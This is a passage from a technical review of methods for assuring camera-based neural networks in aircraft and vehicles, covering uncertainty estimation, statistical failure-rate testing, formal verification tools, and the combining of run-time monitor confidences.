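Recent work on camera-based landing mostly trains the network itself, or an addition to it, to output a variance instead of using a Gaussian process. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners, and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. The training penalty is high when a large error comes with a small predicted variance. It also rises with the variance itself, which discourages the network from predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

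In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) add such outputs to an already trained network. This leaves its original predictions unchanged, so developers do not have to validate them again. The added parts increase computation by 4% to 16%. The researchers then use held-out images to rescale the predicted uncertainties, because errors on training images tend to be smaller than errors in use.

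They found that calibration depended on the shape of the error distribution. For locating people's joints in everyday photographs, normal distributions missed the stated coverage by an average of about 6 percentage points, while a Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors, missed it by less than 1. The normal distribution fitted much better on real landing images, probably because runways vary less than people do. But when they converted the uncertainty in the image into uncertainty about the aircraft's position, it became less well calibrated, partly because small errors in the image grow unevenly at long range.

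On a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, the network failed in several images, and the predicted uncertainties did not consistently reflect these failures. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation system using these uncertainties would give unreliable position estimates too much weight. A variance learned from past errors has no built-in tendency to rise on unfamiliar images, whereas a Gaussian process's variance does, provided the features distinguish those images from the training images.

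Valentin and colleagues anticipated this failure and added a check that does not rely on the predicted uncertainty alone, adapted from a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the detected points, then compares those points with where they should appear in the image given that position and orientation. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation account for only six unknowns, which leaves some redundant information for detecting an inconsistency. The taxiing network's output has no such redundancy because it consists only of a distance and an angle.

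### Large errors and actual failures

Even a perfect prediction of the network's error would not identify every dangerous image. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) trained two failure detectors for TaxiNet, another network for taxiing by camera. One learned from images labeled by the size of the network's error, and the other from labels produced by reachability analysis, which calculates the situations from which the aircraft will end up in an unsafe state. The error-based labels were a poor guide to actual failures, and changing the error threshold did not fix this.

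## Estimating a failure probability from tests and field data

Another way to assess a learned component is to count how often it fails. Pai's target for the emergency braking system, for example, allows at most one missed No Entry sign in 5,000. Developers can run the system past many signs, in a simulator or on an airfield, and calculate how confident they can be that it meets this target. Each encounter with a sign is a trial, and it counts as a failure if the system never confirms the sign.

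### Independent trials with one failure probability

The simplest model assumes that every trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, whatever happened in the other trials. A particular sequence of *s* failures and *r* successes then has probability *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ʳ.

Bayes' theorem also needs a prior for *p*. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), safety engineers commonly use a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Because this prior is constant, the posterior is also proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ʳ. This is the Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *r* + 1. Its mean is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *r* + 2), which is 1/2 before any trials and 1/12 after ten successes.

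If all *n* trials succeed, the posterior probability that *p* is below some limit *b* is:

P(*p* < *b*) = 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁺¹

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ⁺¹ must be no more than 0.05, where n is the number of trials, all without a failure. This takes 29,955 trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the failure-rate limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If any trials fail, more are needed, as the table shows.

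| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 31,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

The first row is Pai's target for signs. In that analysis, an aircraft meets two signs per flight, so 15,000 signs require 7,500 flights. That is a large number, but a fleet or a good simulator could complete them.

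### Rates near one in a billion

The usual limit for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone would require three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

Two redundant channels could each have a much looser limit, but only if they fail independently, and confirming their independence by testing the pair would again take billions of trials.

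A more favorable prior also reduces the number of trials needed. The uniform prior gives the claim "*p* is below 1 in 10,000" a probability of only 1 in 10,000 before testing. The Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2 puts more weight near zero, so about 19,200 failure-free trials are enough instead of 30,000. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that conclusions from few or no failures depend heavily on the choice of prior, which can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

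Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, assessors state only the part of the prior that they can justify. They search all the priors that fit this partial statement for the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this to a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned maneuver or intervenes. Before seeing any operational data, their assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The worst prior that fits this statement puts 90% of the probability exactly at that value and the other 10% just above the limit *b*. After *n* decisions without a failure, the confidence that the limit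 holds is therefore:

0.9 × (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − *b*)ⁿ]

With a limit of one in a billion, the assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 840 million decisions. That is fewer than three billion, but the assessor started at 90%, so the testing added only five percentage points. Most of the confidence comes from the prior, which the assessor needs other evidence to defend.

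### What a single failure does to confidence

Salako and Muhammad then ask how many more successes the assessor needs after one failure. The number depends on whether the records show what kind of failure it was. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene needlessly, and less detailed records may show only that something went wrong.

In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure regains 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion more successes, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. The less detailed records therefore give the more optimistic answer, although one might expect an assessor with less information to be more cautious.

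This happens because the worst-case prior now covers two failure probabilities. It can include the belief that a good monitor almost never makes this mistake, for example only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. Seeing the mistake is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor cannot justify a lower limit on the probability of each type of failure, worst-case confidence drops to zero and no number of successes restores it.

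These are extreme results. Salako and Muhammad point out that nobody could choose the worst prior before seeing which failure occurs, and they don't suggest that assessors should hold it. They advise recording the type of each failure. If the types are missing, they advise repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence.

### Thousands of similar images

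Successive images from the taxiing aircraft's camera are not independent, so they provide much less evidence about the failure rate than the same number of independent trials would. The camera takes ten images per second, or 30,000 in 50 minutes. If these were independent trials, 50 minutes without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

With 12 images of each No Entry sign, 30,000 images cover 2,500 signs. If the 12 results for each sign are fully correlated, there are only 2,500 independent trials, which support a limit of about 1 in 835. Results for different signs may not be independent either if the aircraft passes all of them on the same sunny afternoon.

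One way to model dependence is to let the chance of failure depend on the previous result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. Salako and Muhammad extend the idea to two types of failure and let the assessor state how strongly they believe the trials are independent.

If the assessor has any doubt that the results are independent, worst-case confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 100 rises at first but then falls toward zero as the run of successes gets longer. A very long run without failures could mean that the component is reliable, or that it has stayed in easy conditions where its results hardly vary. If the assessor cannot rule out the second explanation, a longer run eventually favors it. Testing on more images from the same dry runway therefore doesn't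 remove the need to test on images from a wet one.

### Deciding whether the component was right

A simulator automatically supplies the correct answer for each trial, but for field data from a real airfield, a person or a better sensor must determine whether a sign was there.

This is particularly hard when the component changes what happens next. If a monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest using the records to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. They acknowledge that the answer depends on the simulation, and their calculations assume that every label is correct. That assumption is demanding at low failure rates, because reviewers who mislabel one case in 1,000 make more mistakes than a component that fails once in 10,000.

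### Weighting by the operational profile

The calculations so far assume that *p* is the same in every trial. When it varies with the conditions, engineers can estimate it separately for each condition and average the estimates, weighted by the operational profile.

Suppose a sign detector misses 5 signs in 1,000 clear-weather trials and 8 signs in 100 rainy ones. The miss rates are 0.5% and 8%. At an airport where it rains 10% of the time, the overall rate is:

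0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25%

If it rains 50% of the time, the miss rate is 4.25%. Pooling all the trials gives 13 misses in 1,100, or 1.18%, which is correct only for an airport where it rains as often as it did in the tests, about 9% of the time.

The small number of rainy trials also adds uncertainty. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the miss rate in rain runs from about 4% to 15%. This alone puts the overall rate at the rainier airport between 2.3% and 7.8%. The next 100 tests would therefore be much more useful in rain than in clear weather.

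A rare condition can have a looser limit on its failure rate than a common one. If fog makes up 1% of operation, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in fog adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. About 3,000 independent failure-free trials in fog would support that limit, provided that fog is that rare.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Conditions such as "rain" are broad, and a network can behave very differently on two rainy images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weighted sum with much smaller parts. It divides the set of all possible inputs into tiny cells, each containing inputs that are almost the same, such as one image with slight changes to its pixels.

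The quantity they estimate is the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. It is the chance that a classifier gives the wrong label to the next input drawn from the operational profile:

pmi = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells *i*

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

The second term comes from local robustness, the probability that the network gives a specified label to an input drawn at random from a small region. For reliability, the specified label has to be the correct one, because a network that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust but useless. If the network gives the correct label, "No Entry", to 98% of slightly altered versions of an image, local robustness is 0.98 and λᵢ is 0.02.

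Other methods check only whether any altered image in the region can fool the network, which can hide large differences between networks. For one small color photograph, Dong and colleagues found that about 42% of nearby images fooled an ordinary network. For a network trained on deliberately misleading images, the estimated share was about 2 × 10⁻²². A formal verification tool failed to certify either network around that photograph.

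The calculation has four steps:

1. Engineers choose the size of the cells. They find the smallest distance between examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller, so that each cell should have only one correct label.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a smooth bump on every collected example and averaging the bumps.
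3. They test random inputs from each cell. If the cell contains a labeled example, that example supplies the correct label. If the cell is empty, they use the label that the network itself gives most often there. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they conservatively set λᵢ to 1.
4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add the products. They also combine the variances to get an upper confidence bound.

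The weakest point is the treatment of empty cells. If a network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, that label wins the vote and counts as correct, so the cell appears perfectly reliable. Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, but acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if there are regions where the network performs very badly. Such regions are most likely in unfamiliar conditions, where most cells are also empty.

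### Results on points, images and robots

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. With only two coordinates, they could check every cell. The first data set came from a Siemens Mobility challenge and produced 250 × 250 cells.

| Data set | Error on test points | Average λᵢ with equal weights | Estimated pmi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
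| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where the profile also has many points, so the pmi is higher than the equally weighted average. The article gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Its formula gives this bound only if the column labeled as variance contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

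Images have far too many cells for this approach. Splitting the range of each of the 216,000 numbers in one taxiing image in half would create 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ cells. The researchers therefore use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and check only a sample of cells around collected images. They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10), with both ordinary training and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

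| Data set and training | Error on test images | Estimated pmi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the pmi by more than two thirds, because the network became much less sensitive to small changes in its input. An ordinary test would not have measured this improvement. Which network is better depends on how often small changes occur in use. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, although real variations, such as a change in lighting, make some inputs more likely than others.

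The MNIST figures are harder to accept. A representative test set should give an error rate close to the pmi, yet the estimated pmi is 50 times lower than the test error. When the researchers weighted the cells equally, they got a figure above the test error, so the weighting must cause the drop. The cells surround collected images, which the researchers already assume follow the profile. Common kinds of images therefore occur more often among the cells and also receive larger weights, so the calculation appears to count their frequency twice. The researchers do list bias in the selection of cells as an additional source of error.

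They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognize six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the network's mean average precision from 0.92 to 0.85 but improved its estimated reliability. On a real ground robot that recognized five traffic signs, the same training lowered mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and average precision for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. This time the results suggested that adversarial training could make the network less reliable. The article shows the pmi for both vehicles only in graphs.

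A last case compared the cell method with plain random sampling on CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The cell method and 100,000 random samples gave equivalent estimates. This is the most direct check of the method in the article, but a model with 11 inputs is much easier to assess than one that takes a camera image.

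Two of the assumptions that Dong and colleagues discuss matter most for a safety claim. The first is that the collected data represent the operational profile, although developers often collect balanced data so that the network also learns rare classes. The second is that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues call hard to justify in practice. To avoid counting similar images as separate trials, they count only the image in which an object first appears, so the method does not assess whether the network keeps track of the object afterwards.

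### Subjective opinions

The overall failure rate can look precise even when some conditions have hardly any data. Subjective logic addresses this by keeping the amount of evidence visible. It represents what is known about a claim as a subjective opinion, which splits belief into three parts that add up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures, they are:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
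- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*W* is the weight of the prior, usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. An opinion also has a base rate *a*, the probability assigned to the claim before any evidence. The expected probability of success is belief plus *a* times uncertainty. The table applies this to the sign detector, with a base rate of 0.5.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate |
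| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 clear trials, 5 misses | 0.993 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.994 |
| 100 rainy trials, 8 misses | 0.902 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.912 |

Each opinion is equivalent to a Beta distribution for the success probability, with parameters *r* + *aW* and *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*. With *W* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, these become *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, the parameters of the posterior from a uniform prior. Safety engineers can combine opinions inside an assurance case.

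Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of trials. A hundred trials give an uncertainty of about 0.02 whether all of them succeed or half of them fail. Low uncertainty means there is plenty of evidence, favorable or unfavorable.

### One guarantee for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) combine subjective opinions with the weighted sum. Their method divides the operational design domain into situations. Engineers choose a few dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and list the possible values of each. Three dimensions with two values each give eight situations, such as "rain, low wind, night".

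Each situation has its own guarantee, an opinion on whether the component works safely in that situation. Engineers can form an initial opinion from tests and expert judgment, then update it with field data. They can collect this data in shadow mode, where the component runs on the real vehicle but its outputs don't affect safety.

When the software cannot determine for certain which situation the vehicle is in, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the detector misses a sign when there is an 80% chance that it is raining, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure toward the rain guarantee and 0.2 toward the dry guarantee.

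This rule is simple, but it blurs the differences between situations because it ignores the evidence about the weather in the result. With miss rates of 8% in rain and 0.5% in clear weather, a miss raises the probability of rain from 80% to about 98%, so a full Bayesian update would assign nearly the whole failure to rain.

The last step combines the guarantees into an overall opinion, weighting each guarantee by how often its situation occurs. For the sign detector with 10% rain, the expected failure rate is 1.42%. This is slightly above the 1.25% calculated from the raw counts because the prior still has some influence.

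Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS in a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. They started with almost complete uncertainty and simulated 5,000 operating cycles. The estimates moved toward the true rates in all eight situations and stayed more uncertain in the rare ones. This shows the calculation works when its assumptions hold. But the simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test the fractional updates.

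### Detecting people in road images

The second test used a real network, the object detector YOLOv12-Large. The data came from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 road images labeled with weather and time of day. Herd and colleagues trained the network on 70,000 images and evaluated it on 10,000 others. Each person in an image counted as one trial, which succeeded if the network detected that person.

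| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% doesn't show the problem in fog. The figure for fog is based on only 22 people, but its 95% credible interval, about 10% to 44%, is still well below 65%. The interval assumes independent trials, so the evidence is weaker if many of the 22 people appear in the same few images.

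When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the expected detection rate was again 65.3%, as it had to be because they took the weights from the same images. The uncertainty was 21 times higher than in the pooled estimate, about what one would get from 1,150 people instead of 24,650. For bicycles, cars and trucks it was 15 to 25 times higher. They call this account of the uncertainty calibrated, but they did not compare it with results on new data, so the experiment does not show that the extra caution is the right amount.

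They then varied the inputs to see how sensitive the results were. Raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the clear-day estimate by only 0.04 percentage points, from 64.99% to 65.03%, but raised the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3%. Truck detection on foggy nights was an even more extreme case, because the data contained only one truck and the network missed it. CUBICS gives an expected detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, so this estimate mostly reflects the prior.

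Wrong weather labels are a more serious problem. When the researchers relabeled up to half of the clear-day results as other situations, the estimates for those situations became too optimistic. If even 1% of the clear-day results were labeled "foggy, dawn or dusk", the expected detection rate for that situation would rise from 25% to about 51%. By Herd and colleagues' own formula, the extra results would also reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be overconfident as well as too high. This contradicts their argument that such errors mainly make the situations look more alike and do not cause overconfidence.

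Adding dimensions increases the number of rare situations. Ten dimensions with three values each produce 59,049 situations, most with little or no data. With fewer dimensions, each situation groups together cases that differ in important ways. A nearby pedestrian and a distant one count the same in this test, although missing the nearby one is far more dangerous. Conditions that nobody thought to include are not covered by any guarantee and carry no weight in the total.

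### Retrained networks

All of these estimates apply to one version of a network. Retraining can change its output for any image, including images it used to get right. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. CUBICS has no such limit and gives old and new results the same weight, so its guarantees can keep a high confidence level after the component or the environment has changed.

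Developers often retrain a network on the cases it got wrong, so those cases can no longer serve as independent tests. Statisticians have developed ways to carry over some confidence from the previous version, but these methods require an argument that the new version is at least as good.

Without such an argument, the count restarts from zero. A fleet of ten aircraft that each make five flights a day would need 150 days to encounter the 15,000 signs needed for Pai's target. If the developers retrained the network every month, the fleet would never finish the test. They could replay recorded encounters through each new version, as long as those recordings were kept out of the training data and the new version's outputs would not have changed what the camera saw.

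## Verifying under assumptions and monitoring the assumptions

Testing covers only a sample of the inputs a network may receive, while formal verification covers every input in a stated set. Verifying a network alone proves that its output stays within a safe set for all of those inputs. Verifying a whole control loop proves that the vehicle stays within a safe set from every starting state in the stated set. Neither proof applies outside the stated set, so engineers also need to know how likely the vehicle is to be inside it.

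### Reachability in a two-neuron network

The usual technique is reachability analysis, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. If that set lies within the safe set, the property holds.

Suppose a tiny network steers the taxiing aircraft back to the centerline. Its input *x* is the aircraft's offset in meters and its output *y* is the steering angle toward the centerline in degrees. It has two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂:

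h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

This network steers by one degree per meter of offset, up to one degree. Engineers want to prove that the angle stays between 0° and 1.5° for every offset from 0 to 2 m. A negative angle would steer the aircraft away from the centerline.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, so the property holds, but this calculation doesn't prove it. The calculated range is too wide because interval arithmetic combines the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂, even though no single offset produces both.

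Splitting the input set solves the problem. For offsets from 0 to 0.5 m and from 0.5 to 1 m, interval arithmetic gives angles between 0° and 1°. For offsets from 1 to 1.5 m and from 1.5 to 2 m, it gives 0.5° to 1.5°. All four ranges are safe, which completes the proof.

Another remedy is to keep formulas instead of intervals. Between 1 and 2 m, *h*₁ equals *x* and *h*₂ equals *x* − 1, so *y* is exactly 1. The best current tools combine the two ideas by bounding the neurons with linear functions of the input and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

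### What tools can prove about a network

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

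| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

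The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, although some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their operations are harder to bound. Most of the failures on traffic signs come from the networks rather than the tool, because small changes to the image do change the networks' answers.

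Camera images raise a more basic problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images a camera might take of a runway. Most image benchmarks avoid this by testing local robustness, which covers only small changes to one image. The indoor recognition problems come closer to physical reality by moving the camera, but typical movements are a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than a taxiing aircraft moves between two images.

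The taxiing problems in the table use a different approach. Their designers feed the controller artificial camera images from a generative network. The combined network has only four inputs: the cross-track error, the heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Engineers can easily state ranges for four numbers. Nine of the tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so even a proof for its whole input range leaves out snow if the generator never learned to produce it.

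The tools also make mistakes. The organizers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. Some errors may go undetected. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but the designers of that benchmark removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs in a form that can expose such errors.

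### Adding the vehicle

A proof about the steering network alone doesn't show that the aircraft stays near the centerline, because the aircraft's motion determines the network's next input. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method for verifying the network and the physical system together. Tools for physical systems could handle the curved motion of most vehicles but did not accept neural networks, while tools for networks relied on piecewise-linear constraints, which cannot describe that motion.

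Verisig turns the network into something the second kind of tool accepts. It applies to networks whose neurons use the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which satisfies a simple differential equation:

dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ)

A network of such neurons is therefore equivalent to a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden jumps. Ivanov and colleagues connect it to a model of the vehicle and analyze the combined system with an existing reachability tool. They tried this on a controller trained by reinforcement learning and on a network that imitates a conventional predictive controller.

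The main difficulty in a loop is that errors accumulate. Suppose one degree of steering moves the aircraft half a meter toward the centerline before the next command. From an offset of 1 to 2 m, the small network above steers by exactly 1°, so the next offset is between 0.5 and 1.5 m, and the next angle is between 0.5° and 1°. A tool that treats the offset and the angle as unrelated then calculates a range of offsets from 0 to 1.25 m, although the true range is 0.25 to 1 m. The extra width carries over into each later step, and after many steps the calculated set may reach the unsafe region even if no real trajectory does.

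For this reason, tools for control loops handle much smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's comparison of four such tools on 12 problems. Each network has at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

All four tools verified an adaptive cruise controller, each in less than four seconds. The proof shows that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. It assumes, among other things, that the following car's initial speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s.

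A quadrotor drone with 12 state variables was much harder. One tool took 33 seconds to verify that it reaches and holds the right height. Another took 58 minutes and had to split the starting states into 1,024 parts. A third succeeded only when the range of each starting position and speed was reduced by a factor of 100. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem with just four state variables, although simulated flights looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the problem's safety limit, a curved function of position and speed.

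Training can make a controller easier to verify. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The result also depends on details of the model. Three tools verified that a controller brings a pendulum into a given range of angles within the required time. The fourth, immrax, found a violation, but its model had the controller reacting continuously, whereas the other models had it updating its command every 0.05 seconds. Each result can be correct for its model, but only the one whose model matches the real controller is useful.

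### From a proof to a probability

For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could avoid specifying camera images by making the network's accuracy an assumption. Suppose they prove that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centerline for the next five seconds if two assumptions hold:

- A₁: the network's error stays below 0.5 m.
- A₂: the aircraft responds to steering as the model predicts.

Let *A* mean that both assumptions hold. The probability of safety is then:

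P(safe) = P(safe given A) × P(A) + P(safe given not A) × P(not A)

If the proof is sound and the model is faithful, P(safe given A) is 1. The second term cannot be negative, so P(safe) is at least P(A). The conditional proof therefore gives a lower bound that can serve as an assurance measure. If there is a 1% chance that the verifier has a bug, or that the model is wrong in a way that A₂ does not cover, the bound drops by at most one percentage point.

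The bound is often pessimistic, because an aircraft can stay safe after an assumption fails. A brief error of 0.6 m, for example, violates A₁ but may do no harm.

The Gaussian process described earlier could estimate the probability of A₁, but it predicts the error for one image at a time. At ten images per second, A₁ must hold for 50 images in a row. If each error is below 0.5 m with 99.9% probability, all 50 are below it with at least 95% probability, however the errors depend on one another. At 99% per image, this lower bound falls to 50%. The per-image probabilities must therefore be accurate far into the tail of the error distribution, where the 2019 experiment provides little evidence.

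### Monitoring the assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use this inequality to calculate confidence while a vehicle operates. Their method has three steps:

1. Engineers find the conditions under which verification succeeds. They divide the possible starting states and model parameters into boxes, use simulations to discard boxes that are clearly unsafe, and run the verifier on the rest. They then express the verified conditions as a logical formula made of simpler assumptions, such as "A₁ and A₂".
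2. They build a run-time monitor for each assumption. It outputs a calibrated probability that the assumption holds.
3. They combine the monitors' outputs with a function that suits the formula.

The formula can also contain "or". If a vehicle has two cameras and needs only one, the assumption is "camera 1 works or camera 2 works". Whatever its form, the formula must imply the conditions the verifier checked, or the proof does not apply.

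Many monitors are poorly calibrated at first. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which converts each output *m* to its log-odds, log(*m* / (1 − *m*)), applies a linear function and converts the result back to a probability. They fit the linear function to past outputs for which they know whether the assumption held. A weight λ sets how strongly the fit penalizes overconfidence relative to underconfidence. A value of 0.5 penalizes both equally, and higher values make the monitor more cautious.

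Such data are hard to get when an assumption concerns something that nobody can observe directly outside a simulator, such as tire grip or sensor bias. When no monitor can track an assumption, confidence in it has to come from a fixed estimate based on tests or field data. This estimate doesn't change when conditions do, and when two assumptions must both hold, the combined confidence can't exceed it.

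### Combining two monitors

Suppose the monitors for A₁ and A₂ output 0.95 and 0.90. Ruchkin and colleagues propose five ways to combine these values when both assumptions must hold.

| Method | Calculation for outputs M₁ and M₂ | Result for 0.95 and 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | M₁ × M₂ | 0.855 |
| Power product | (M₁ × M₂)² | 0.731 |
| Weighted average | w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, with more weight on the less variable monitor | 0.925 with equal weights |
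| Logistic regression | 1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁M₁ − w₂M₂)) | Depends on the fitted weights |
| Sequential Bayes | Previous confidence × P(M₁, M₂ given A) / P(M₁, M₂) | Depends on the data |

The first three methods let separate teams develop the monitors. The last two require data that record both monitors' outputs together with whether both assumptions held.

The product is exact if the assumptions are independent and both outputs are correct. If their dependence is unknown, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90. A₁ fails 5% of the time and A₂ 10%. If they never fail together, at least one fails 15% of the time, which leaves 0.85. If A₁ fails only when A₂ does, at least one fails 10% of the time, which leaves 0.90. The weighted average of 0.925 is above this range, so it is too high whatever the dependence.

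Assuming independence makes little difference here, because 0.855 is only half a percentage point above the worst case. The assumption matters much more at lower confidence. For outputs of 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30, but without independence the true probability can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

Ruchkin and colleagues describe the independence assumption as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes independence a conservative assumption. If rain makes the network inaccurate and the runway slippery, the two assumptions tend to fail together, so the product of their probabilities underestimates how often both hold. The warning about shared causes does apply to redundant sensors, such as two cameras, because fog can blind both at once, just as it can hide a No Entry sign from both the pilot and the camera.

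### Bounds on the calibration error

The product may also be wrong because the monitors themselves are. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their largest calibration errors, meaning the largest gap between stated probability and observed frequency at any confidence level. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average calibration error of the product is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and:

√(Var(M₁) × Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

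For example, if both errors are 0.05 and both outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.14. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, which makes it almost useless.

The bound for the product requires three conditions:

- At any given value of the combined confidence, the two assumptions are independent.
- Once a monitor's output is known, the combined confidence gives no further information about that monitor's assumption.
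- Knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor's output.

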